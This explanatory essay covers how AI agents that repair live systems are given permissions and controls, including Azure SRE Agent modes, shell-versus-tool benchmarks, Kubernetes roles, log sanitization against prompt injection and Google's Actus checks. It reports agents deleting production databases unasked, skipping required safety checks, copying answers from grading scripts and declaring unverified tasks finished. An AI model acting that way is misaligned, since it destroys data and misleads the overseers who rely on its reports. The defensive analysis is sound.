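A new agent can only read until a customer grants it more permissions. After that, its mode determines which actions need approval. The agent as a whole defaults to Review, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. The documentation recommends Review for production incidents, so customers have to change the plan's setting to follow that advice. Even Review mode requires approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails and post messages without approval.

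A *Run Modes* page for a product demonstration shows the difference with a repair much like the one in the shop. Checkout fails because an environment variable has the wrong value. In Review mode, the agent proposes resetting the variable and waits for someone to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it resets the variable and reports that checkout works again.

Administrators can set rules for particular commands as well. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* gives an example that lets `kubectl get` run freely, asks for approval before `kubectl apply` and denies `kubectl delete`. But in Autonomous mode the product approves the "ask" commands automatically, so only a "deny" rule reliably stops a command there. (Administrators can also write scripts that override even these denials.)

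Microsoft describes stricter limits in an engineering article from August 2026. It says that every change currently requires human approval, that deletions are blocked, and that the team is building a way to let low-risk changes run unattended. The article may describe Microsoft's own use of the agent, while the documentation describes what customers can choose.

Yet *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (Shamir_AbdulAziz, 2026) reports that the agent autonomously handled more than 35,000 incidents inside Microsoft in nine months. "Handled" may include incidents that the agent only investigated. None of these sources reports how many changes the agent made without approval, which a company would need to know to judge the risk of broad write access.

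### What shell-only agents have achieved since SWE-agent

In 2024, the best evidence favoured purpose-built tools. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave a coding agent special commands for finding, viewing and editing files. They tested it on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18.0% of the tasks, compared with 11.0% for an agent that had only a shell. (The paper's summary gives a larger difference of 10.7 points, which matches the score of a shell agent that received no worked example.)

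The tools seem to have compensated for weaknesses of the model. With only a shell, the model often rewrote a whole file to change a few lines, and it got no feedback on whether the edit had worked. Removing the special editor lowered the score from 18.0% to 10.3%, and removing only the automatic check that rejected edits with syntax errors lowered it to 15.0%.

A poorly designed tool could lower the agent's score. The agent scored 12.0% with a search tool that showed results one at a time, compared with 15.7% with no search tool. The agent tended to look through every result and use up its budget.

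SWE-agent showed that adding good tools to a shell helped a 2024 model. Its agent could still use ordinary shell commands, so the experiment didn't test the effect of removing the shell, although it is sometimes taken as evidence for restriction.

The same developers later built mini-SWE-agent. Its only tool is bash, the standard Linux shell, according to its page on PyPI, a public library of Python software. *Mini-SWE-agent scores up to 74% on SWE-bench in 100 lines of Python* reports its best result. SWE-bench now uses this agent to compare language models. The increase from 18% to 74% comes largely from better models, and the two scores are for different selections of tasks. Still, the 74% score shows that a strong model can repair many bugs without a special editor.

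A better test of the interface keeps the model the same. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, did this on two collections of office tasks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with shared applications and coworkers, and APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law. These are the average scores:

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
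|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs that can call only the typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell only | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

The shell-only agents scored higher than those with typed tools in every column and used 19 to 72% fewer tokens. Adding typed tools to the shell made no detectable difference.

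The agents in the restricted-programs row could write loops and combine many calls in one step, as they could in a shell, but they could act only through the typed tools. They did little better than agents that called the tools one by one, so the shell's advantage probably comes from what it can reach or from the models' familiarity with it. The researchers wrote the 60 typed tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, and they note that the tools don't cover everything an agent could reach from the shell. A more complete set might have narrowed the gap.

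While the researchers were developing the test, some agents also used the shell in unintended ways. Some copied answers from the public grading scripts, and others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked both routes before the reported runs. On TheAgentCompany, the most common failure of agents with a shell was declaring a task finished without checking it, which would be a serious problem in an agent that repairs live systems.

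Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where a company can isolate what the agent runs, and programs restricted to typed tools where security rules require a fixed catalogue. An agent that repairs a live system fits neither case neatly, because its analysis can run in isolation but its repair has to reach the system that customers use.

### The case for restriction

An agent's interface limits the harm it can do. If `restore_variable` is its only way to change the shop, the worst it can do is undo a change that somebody made on purpose. An engineer can work out this limit from the list of actions, without predicting how the model will behave.

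How well this limit works depends on which actions are on the list. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to "clean up old records" that calls a typed tool, `delete_records`, with a wildcard that matches far too many records. The tool does only one thing, but it can affect the whole table. The limit also fails if the agent can achieve the same effect another way. Microsoft found that its agent could still carry out an action blocked in one tool through a different channel.

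A company can also limit the damage by controlling what a shell can reach. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of the company SaaStr during a code freeze. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt this incident offline. In one version, the project's tests used the production database, and current models wiped its data in about half of the sessions. In a matched version, the tests used a temporary database, and the production data survived all 15 sessions. This is a strong argument for keeping production credentials away from coding agents, but an agent whose job is to repair the production database needs some access to it.

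A fixed set of actions also lets a program check typed parameters before anything runs. It can confirm that the service exists and refuse a request for 10,000 copies of it. A shell command is much harder to check because it may be a program whose effect depends on results that don't exist until it runs. In the shop example, the second line of the shell program applies whatever the first line finds.

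But a valid request can still be wrong. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of reported failures of coding agents, counts 48 incidents with direct financial loss. Most involved agents that ordered too many cloud resources with commands that passed syntax checks. A limit on quantity would have caught some of these, but it would not catch an agent that picks the wrong target because the request was vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on vague instructions for operations work, where one command with the wrong scope can act directly on live data. If a company has two old test databases and an engineer asks the agent to remove "the old one", a type check will accept either database.

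Sometimes an agent acts on the right target without the evidence it needs. Microsoft's agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent remembered an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. A fixed set of allowed actions could easily have included this shutdown, and checking its parameters would have found nothing wrong.

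Restriction also matters because small error rates add up over many actions. If each command has a probability p of being destructive, and errors are independent, then:

```
P(at least one destructive command in n)  =  1 - (1 - p)^n
```

*InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents on infrastructure tasks, gives a rough estimate of p. Its reviewers flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands, or 0.16%. Most of these probed the test program, but 3 were destructive file operations. They included deleting a database's live data on one machine and wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its group. At that rate, about 1 in 5,500, an agent would have a 63% chance of running at least one destructive command in 5,500 commands. Runs averaged 32 commands each, so 5,500 commands would cover about 170 incidents.

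*InfraBench* warns that these counts are not a calibrated risk rate, since the review may have missed some harmful commands. The flags were also clustered, with all 27 coming from 16 of the 515 recorded runs and 19 of the 22 flags for probing coming from a single task. If destructive commands cluster in the same way, a company could avoid many of them by restricting a few risky kinds of repair, such as those that delete stored data, and leaving the rest open.

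### A break-even calculation

Whether broad shell access is worth the risk depends on how many more incidents it resolves and how much the rare disasters cost. Suppose the ticket agency has 1,000 incidents a year. An agent with a fixed set of actions resolves 60% of them, and an agent with a shell resolves 75%. Each unresolved incident costs $2,000 in extra downtime and engineers' time. A destructive error costs $1.5 million, and only the agent with the shell can make one. These figures are invented.

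```
gain per incident  =  (0.75 - 0.60) x $2,000      =  $300

break-even rate    =  $300 / $1,500,000           =  0.0002
```

The shell is worth having if it causes fewer than one destructive error in 5,000 incidents, which for this agency means fewer than one every five years. If the fixed list can also cause destructive errors, that limit applies to the difference between the shell's error rate and the list's.

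The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Extra incidents resolved with a shell | Cost of a destructive error | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | $1.5 million | 1 in 5,000 incidents |
| 15 percentage points | $50,000 | 1 in 167 incidents |
| 5 percentage points | $1.5 million | 1 in 15,000 incidents |

A good backup could reduce the cost of an error from $1.5 million to $50,000, which would let the agency tolerate 30 times as many errors. Being able to recover from mistakes may therefore matter more than exactly how broad the interface is.

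The three destructive operations in *InfraBench* occurred in at most 3 of 515 runs, or 0.58%, which is about 29 times the break-even rate in the first row. Giving the agent a shell may still be justified, because deleting one copy of a database is often harmless if other copies survive. The shell's benefits would still outweigh the losses if fewer than 1 in 29 destructive operations caused the full loss and the rest caused none.

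The agency could hardly measure such a low rate from its own experience. If an agent has caused no disaster in n incidents, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, the agency would need 15,000 incidents without a disaster, which would take 15 years. By then it would have replaced the model many times. The calculation also uses averages, and a company that would go bankrupt from a single $1.5 million loss should demand a much lower rate.

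### Broad reading and broad writing

The calculation so far treats breadth as one choice, but the shell's extra 15 percentage points could have two sources. The agent may find more causes because it can read anything and write its own analysis programs. Or it may find the cause with either interface, but need a repair that isn't in the fixed set of actions.

If 10 of the 15 points come from better read access, the agency could combine broad read access with a fixed list of repairs and gain $200 per incident, with much less risk of a destructive error. Adding broad write access would gain another $100, so it would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than one destructive error in 15,000 incidents.

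The evidence for broad access mostly concerns reading from a system. Azure's rise to 75% was in investigations, and the tool-design study by Luo and colleagues, in which the strongest model did best with its own code, tested only diagnosis. Mak and colleagues' tasks did include changes, such as creating files and updating shared applications, but not repairs to a live system. None of these comparisons varied what an agent could change while keeping what it could read the same. The quota request shows that broad write access can help with an unforeseen problem, but it is a single case, and filing a support ticket is much less dangerous than most changes to a live system.

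A company can therefore make a good case from the present evidence for giving agents broad read access, but broad write access needs a separate justification. Microsoft already provides separate tools for the read and write commands of both `az` and `kubectl`. Google likewise sends its agents' actions through a separate, restricted route.

Read-only access still needs some limits. A large query can slow down a busy database, and Microsoft blocks even read-only `az keyvault` commands because they could expose secrets. Somebody also has to classify commands correctly as read or write, and some, like `kubectl exec`, can do either.

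## Permissions, and why instructions alone do not limit an agent

A company that wants its agent to read widely but change little can put an instruction such as "never delete production data" in the agent's prompt, but the model may fail to follow it. The company can also give the agent credentials that don't allow deletion. The database then enforces the limit by rejecting any deletion request made with those credentials, regardless of the model's reasoning.

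To follow the instruction, the agent has to recognize that a command deletes something and that the data belongs to production. If it is wrong about either, it can break the rule even while citing it with approval at every step of its reasoning. It may also skip a rule that becomes hard to follow, as Microsoft's agent did when it went ahead with a shutdown after only three of five required safety checks.

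Instructions are still useful for rules that no permission can express, such as "ask an engineer if the evidence is thin". They probably also reduce how often an agent attempts something harmful. But testing cannot prove that a model will always follow an instruction, since it may comply a thousand times and then fail. An engineer can test an enforced limit by using the agent's credentials to send the forbidden request to a test copy of the system. If the copy rejects the request and production has the same settings, production will reject it too.

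### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. An agent that investigates incidents at the ticket agency needs to read telemetry and settings, but it does not need access to customers' card numbers or permission to delete a database.

The principle is much older than AI agents. It is also central to the main official guidance of 2026 on agents' privileges, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it jointly, and one of them, the NSA (2026), announced it on 30 April. The agencies advise companies never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. Taken literally, this advice rules out most repairs to a live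 system. A company that uses agents for such repairs can still follow the agencies' more specific recommendations.

One safeguard is to give every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. An agent often runs under the account of the engineer who starts it, with all of that engineer's permissions. If the agent has a separate account, administrators can give it fewer permissions than the engineer has and can see in the access logs which of the two made a change.

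A separate account creates a new problem if the agent has more permissions than the people who give it tasks. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an agent installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. Somebody outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. A company can prevent this by checking the requester's permissions as well as the agent's. It should check both at every action, because permissions checked only at startup may be out of date by the time the agent uses them.

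Short-lived credentials limit how long a forgotten or stolen copy remains useful. Suppose the ticket agency issues its agent a new 15-minute credential for each of 1,000 incidents a year. A valid credential then exists for at most 250 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 3% of the time, whereas a permanent key works all year. Expiry doesn't protect against mistakes the agent makes within the 15 minutes.

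Companies also have engineers try out changes in a staging environment, a copy of the live system that is kept separate from production. The separation protects production only if the two environments use different credentials. If one key works in both, an agent that mistakes production for staging can damage the live system.

### Kubernetes roles for reading and for one kind of change

Kubernetes can enforce least privilege through role-based access control. An administrator writes a role, which lists permitted operations, and binds it to an account. Every kubectl command that inspects or changes the cluster goes to the API server, which identifies the account and rejects the request unless one of the account's roles permits it.

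This role lets an agent read most of what it would need to diagnose a fault in the online shop:

```
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: shop-reader
  namespace: shop
rules:
- apiGroups: ["", "apps"]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "services", "events", "deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

The `verbs` are the permitted operations, and these three only read. The `resources` are the kinds of object the agent may read. A deployment is the object that records how a service should run, including the number of copies and the environment variables. (`apiGroups` are the categories into which Kubernetes sorts its objects.) The `namespace` confines the role to one part of the cluster. If an agent with only this role tries to delete the frontend, it gets an error like this:

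```
Error from server (Forbidden): deployments.apps "frontend" is forbidden:
User "system:serviceaccount:shop:agent" cannot delete resource
"deployments" in API group "apps" in the namespace "shop"
```

The role doesn't list `pods/exec`, so the server also rejects `kubectl exec`, and nobody has to decide whether a particular use of that command reads or writes. The role leaves out secrets too, which are the objects where Kubernetes stores passwords and keys.

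An administrator who wants the agent to handle surges in traffic can add one more rule:

```
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments/scale"]
  resourceNames: ["frontend"]
  verbs: ["get", "update", "patch"]
```

The agent can now change only how many copies of the frontend run. But the rule doesn't restrict the number, so the agent could set it to zero and take the shop offline. To prevent this, engineers need a further check on the content of the request, such as a minimum of two copies.

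Neither role lets the agent repair the shop when CART_ADDR is missing. That variable is one field of the frontend's deployment, and Kubernetes roles apply to whole objects or to a few predefined parts of them, such as the number of copies. Permission to edit the deployment would let the agent restore the variable, but it would also let the agent replace the program that the frontend runs. Engineers who want the agent to restore the variable and change nothing else in the deployment have to build a small service like the `restore_variable` action from the earlier example. The service has permission to edit the deployment, and the agent only has permission to call the service.

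### Why a command's name is a poor guide to its effect

Companies also restrict agents with lists of allowed and forbidden commands. Microsoft's example policy, for instance, allows `kubectl get` and denies `kubectl delete`. Such a list filters commands by their wording, which may be a poor guide to their effects. `kubectl delete pod` is often harmless because Kubernetes starts a replacement. `kubectl scale` sounds like routine maintenance but can shut down a whole service.

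A command with an even more harmless-sounding name reportedly erased a live database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the event to 28 July 2026. A developer had connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reconstructs the event from the developer's Reddit post.

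The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma is a toolkit for managing databases from program code, and "diff" is the usual name for a command that compares two things and reports the differences. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains why this comparison can erase data:

1. A project keeps a folder of migrations, which are scripts that record each change to the database's structure.
2. To find out what structure the scripts produce, Prisma runs them in a second, temporary database, called the shadow database.
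3. If the user has specified which database to use for this, Prisma resets it first.

The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma cleared the production database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, including those for users and their reviews. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

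A list of forbidden commands would have stopped this one only if somebody had known to include `prisma migrate`. Forbidding "delete" and "drop" would not have been enough. Database permissions would have been a more reliable safeguard, because the database receives the actual instructions to remove tables, whichever program sends them. If the agent's credentials had allowed only reading, the database would have rejected the reset.

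Prisma's documentation recommends a similar safeguard for MySQL databases, advising administrators to grant the right to drop tables only on databases whose names begin with the shadow database's prefix. It also warns users not to enter the same address for the main database and the shadow database, since this might delete all their data. That warning is also an instruction, so it protects only users who read it and apply it correctly.

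### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted its production database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the company that hosted the database, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence:

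1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it came across a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Permissions can't prevent a bad plan, but they could have made this one fail.
2. The agent looked for an API token, a key with which a program proves its authority, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. *Limit:* the company keeps tokens out of the files that the agent can read, or uses tokens that expire quickly.
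3. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account. *Limit:* least privilege, here a token that works only for domains.
4. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold production data. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. *Limit:* separate credentials, so that an agent working on staging has none that production accepts.
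5. Railway deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. *Limit:* a waiting period. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the interface for programs did not.
6. The company's own backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. *Limit:* backups that the same credentials can't delete. These wouldn't have saved the volume, but they would have saved the data.

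Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane passes on the news from Railway's chief executive. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS is running again "with all their data". Railway had kept off-site copies in case of disasters such as a fire, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable in its interface. Crane's description of a permanent loss, which many reports repeated, is out of date. His customers still had to work for about three days without their recent records.

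The agent also had instructions. One of Cursor's rules prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. Crane concludes that a system prompt is "advisory, not enforcing". The git rule also had a gap. Git tracks versions of source code, and deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command, so the agent didn't break the letter of the rule. The agent later wrote that deleting a volume was far worse than anything the rule mentioned, but it evidently hadn't applied the rule that way when it deleted the volume.

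Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that users can restrict one to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have helped, because the restrictions he describes limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live service's domains would have to work in production, where it might also have been able to delete the volume. He mentions finer permissions only for apps that users authorize through a login page.

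Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. It recommends that agents connect through its Model Context Protocol server, which uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose the accessible projects and offers a fixed set of tools. The server limits what an agent can reach, but within the chosen projects the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" therefore goes too far.

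Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a production volume in much the same way. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer explains that they meant to delete a different volume. A Railway employee replied that this kind of request deletes a volume immediately and permanently. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so this was probably a human mistake. The 48-hour delay would have protected that customer too.

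### Replit, Kiro and Codex

When Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database in July 2025, the company also had only an instruction where it needed an enforced limit. It had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system, but the agent still had write access to the database. An administrator could have enforced the freeze by withdrawing that access until the freeze ended. The offline reconstruction of the incident supports this, since the production data survived every session in which the tests used a temporary database.

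In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour outage that the Financial Times later linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report. Engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight. Kiro reportedly had the permissions of a human operator, and AWS did not require a second engineer to review such changes.

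Amazon disputes this account. It says the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for permission before every action by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

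Amazon's account supports the case for enforced limits. If Kiro was using the engineer's role, a separate, narrower role for the agent might well have prevented the outage. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't explain who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers agents as well as people.

Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6, running in the Codex coding agent, unexpectedly deleted files on users' own computers. Most occurred when users had given Codex full access and turned off the sandbox. The model tried to set up a temporary directory by changing the setting that gives the location of the user's home directory, then deleted the home directory by mistake. With the sandbox on, the model could have made the same mistake without reaching the user's files.

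A company outside the technology industry can face the same problem when its customers use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) comments on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had not approved either method. If the booking system had let each account change only its own bookings, it would have rejected the removal. The gym can't write the instructions for its customers' agents, so it has to rely on limits in its own system.

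### Failures of the agent or of the permissions

Amazon treats the Kiro outage as an access control problem and denies that the agent's autonomy caused it. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". GeekWire noted that the story spread partly because it raised the question of who or what is responsible when an agent causes damage. In the Claude Opus 5 case, Antipov blames both the agent's mistake and its unrestricted access to production.

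Both explanations can be true, because the damage required an agent that chose a harmful action and a system that allowed it:

```
expected number of     number of       share that         share of those
destructive         =  actions     x   are destructive  x that the system
actions                                                   allows
```

Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, attempts something destructive in 1 of every 1,000, and has permissions that allow half of those attempts. The expected number of destructive actions is then 5. If the company tightens the permissions so that they allow only 2% of the attempts, it falls to 0.2. A model that made half as many mistakes would reduce it from 5 to 2.5. (These figures are invented.)

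Amazon's strongest point is that the same role would have been dangerous whoever used it, and the human mistake at Railway supports this. But an agent may take far more actions than an engineer, and a larger share of them may be destructive. An engineer might have used the overbroad role for years without deciding to delete and recreate a system that customers were using. The same role can therefore be safe enough for people but too risky for an agent.

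Abdelwahab makes a similar argument about agents in general. He thinks an agent may not grasp that a business depends on the volume it is deleting, and that after a mistake it tends to carry on where a person would stop and ask for help. He offers no data for the comparison, and none can be drawn from the public cases, because they include only what somebody chose to report. Nobody has counted how often agents or engineers with similar permissions did the same work safely.

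Engineers need to know which factor they can change more than who is to blame. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the agent did not need to delete production data to do its task. Companies can solve cases like these almost entirely with permissions, because they can remove that access without interfering with the agent's work.

Permissions reduce risk less for an agent that repairs production systems, because some of the changes it needs to make are dangerous if it picks the wrong target or the wrong time. For example, an agent with permission to restart the payment service can restart it during the busiest hour of the year. Once a company has removed every permission the agent doesn't need, the remaining risk depends on the agent's judgment and on the approvals, dry runs and rollback procedures in place.

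The agent's goal also affects this remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. Each change might be within its permissions. To prevent this, the company has to treat security settings as a separate permission and withhold it. The agencies also recommend that no agent be able to change its own privileges, because every other limit would then depend on the agent's judgement again.

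### Text from outsiders in logs

Logs can contain text from outsiders, such as a name that a customer typed into a form, and a model that reads this text may treat it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. A model may fail to follow an instruction to ignore such text, as it may with any other instruction, so companies need defences that don't depend on the model's judgement.

One defence is to sanitize the fields before the agent reads them. The program that serves the logs can pass on numbers, times and the names of known services, and replace whatever customers supplied with a neutral description:

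```
before   14:07:31 ERROR booking-service: invalid name (text typed by customer)
after    14:07:31 ERROR booking-service: invalid name [text removed, 212 characters]
```

It makes sense to keep the error messages that the company's own programmers wrote and remove the parts that came from outside. The agent then still learns which service failed, when, and why. Removing all free text would be safer, but it would also remove evidence, because some faults differ only in the words of an error message, such as "certificate expired". Outside text is difficult to remove when it is mixed into the same string as the programmers' words, so this works much better if programmers record the two in separate fields from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends sanitizing all of an agent's inputs and adding filters for malicious instructions, but says these controls only partly reduce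 the risks.

The stronger defence is to give no write authority to the agent that reads the logs. The agencies recommend separate roles with clear boundaries, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator". At the ticket agency, the reader would investigate the incident and submit a proposal. The actuator would be a separate program with its own credentials, and it would accept only proposals in a fixed form:

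```
action:   restart_service
service:  payment-service
```

The actuator checks that the action is on its list and that the service exists. It never receives the log text or the reader's free-form explanation, so an outsider's text can't reach the program that makes changes. If the actuator were a second language model that read the reader's whole report, much of this protection would disappear.

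A misled reader can still propose restarting a healthy service, and the actuator would treat the request as valid. An outsider could therefore cause harm only through the actions on the list, and the company can reduce that harm further by capping how often the actuator restarts the same service.

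## Checking an action before it runs and undoing it afterwards

Google has put a separate control layer called Actus between its agents and its live systems. The agent that responds to production alerts, AI Operator, investigates an incident and chooses a repair but can't run the repair itself. It has to send a request to Actus, which checks the proposed change and then either carries it out or asks an engineer to approve it.

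### Draining a cell

Papapanagiotou and colleagues use the example of draining a cell, which is a group of machines in a data centre. Engineers drain a cell by removing it from the list of a load balancer, the program that divides incoming requests among the cells. Suppose that requests to one cell keep failing and AI Operator decides to drain it:

1. The agent selects the drain tool from a list of available repairs and sends Actus an `EvaluateAction` request. It can't send a script.
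2. Actus fills in the parameters and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. It performs a dry run of the plan.
4. It checks that the action concerns an open incident.
5. It checks that the other cells have enough spare capacity, that no other action conflicts with this one, and that the request is within global rate limits.
6. If the checks pass, Actus drains the cell. If it calculates a high risk or finds production in an unusual state, it sends the plan to an engineer instead.
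7. Actus keeps querying the infrastructure to find out whether the drain succeeded. AI Operator waits for a set period, and if the alert hasn't cleared, it investigates again and looks for another repair.

The checks on capacity and on other actions are necessary because the same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous at another. Suppose a service has four equal cells, each running at 60% of its capacity in normal traffic and 80% at the daily peak (the figures are invented):

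```
load on each remaining cell  =  total load / cells remaining

normal traffic, one cell drained      4 x 60% / 3  =   80%
peak traffic, one cell drained        4 x 80% / 3  =  107%
normal traffic, two cells drained     4 x 60% / 2  =  120%
```

At peak traffic, draining one cell overloads the other three. In normal traffic, two agents could each calculate that draining one cell is safe, then overload the service when both do it, so a single program has to check both requests. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) gives another example: returning a service to its previous version is generally safe, but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration.

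A dry run can miss mistakes that only show up under real traffic. If an agent mistypes the address of the cart service in the online shop, the dry run still succeeds:

```
kubectl set env deployment/frontend CART_ADDR=cart:8008 --dry-run=server
deployment.apps/frontend env updated (server dry run)
```

Kubernetes confirms that it would accept the change. It doesn't test whether any service answers at that address, so the agent also needs to watch the result after it runs the real command.

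Google's "Red Button" lets engineers pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or revoke every agent's permission to act without approval. Pausing can be dangerous. If an agent shuts down every copy of a service to install a fix, and somebody presses the button before it restarts them, the service stays off. Engineers therefore need to see how far each plan has got and be able to finish or reverse it.

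### Autonomy levels

Google distinguishes five autonomy levels. Software does the monitoring at all of them, and the other steps divide as follows:

| Autonomy level | Investigate | Approve | Act | Manage a repair of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | person | person | person | person |
| 1 | software | person | person | person |
| 2 | software | person | software | person |
| 3 | software | software | software | person |
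| 4 | software | software | software | software |

Reaching autonomy level 1 mostly requires that investigation tools exist and that engineers use them. For level 2, Google needs confidence that the agent proposes the right repairs, and a safe way to carry them out. Level 3 has much stricter requirements because nobody reviews the action before it runs. The agent must first show a sustained, statistically significant success rate against verified records of past incidents, and even then it may act without review only in specific, well-defined situations. At level 4, an agent has to handle unfamiliar incidents from start to finish, including trying a different repair or reversing one that did harm.

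The test counts a repair as correct only if the agent names the same program and version as the verified record, so "roll back" alone is not enough. These records come from the incident software, which suggests which repairs the engineer made, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. An engineer in a hurry might accept a wrong one, and the test would then score an agent as correct for making the same mistake. A success rate also doesn't show how bad the failures are. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time might restart a healthy service or take down a region.

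According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, AI Operator works at autonomy level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. They write that it has run successfully across thousands of incidents. The design is sensible, but they don't publish how many of these runs ended in an action, how often the action was wrong, or how often Actus stopped a harmful one, so outsiders can't tell from the paper how well it works.

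### The Stratus undo rule

Checks before an action can't catch every mistake, so Stratus, the research agent from the SREGym tests, also measures the system's health afterwards and undoes a repair that has made it worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, call this rule Transactional No-Regression. They start from a measure of how badly the system is doing:

```
severity  =  w1 x alerts
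           + w2 x breaches of service agreements
           + w3 x unhealthy machines
```

The weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive numbers, and severity is infinite if the whole system is down. Each attempt at a repair is a transaction, a group of commands that Stratus either keeps or reverses as a whole:

1. Stratus records the current state, s_pre. This is the checkpoint.
2. It runs at most K commands, which bring the system to a new state, s_post. The researchers set K to 20.
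3. If severity(s_post) is no higher than severity(s_pre), Stratus commits, meaning that it keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores s_pre and can try another repair.

No transaction can end with a higher severity than it started with. Chen and colleagues use this to prove, by induction over the sequence of transactions, that severity between transactions never exceeds its level at the start of the incident.

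The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. Two of the paper's examples install a new version of a service by shutting down all its copies and starting them again:

```
                       severity during the repair     severity afterwards
working version        15 -> 22 -> 11                 11 (kept)
faulty version         15 -> 24 -> 30                 15 (undone)
```

Chen and colleagues call the temporary rises in severity "hidden" because Stratus's other agents don't see them, although customers do. In the second example, severity doubles before Stratus undoes the change. The 20-command limit keeps these rises from lasting indefinitely, but a single command can be enough to shut down a service.

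### What the guarantee assumes

The proof depends on three stated assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, undoing restores the checkpoint exactly, and each transaction has a limited number of commands.

Stratus enforces the first with a lock, but the lock controls only its own agents. An engineer, a scheduled release or another company's agent could still change the same service during a transaction. Stratus might then undo that change along with its own, or measure the combined effect of both. The Stratus paper acknowledges that its method cannot handle several agents writing at once.

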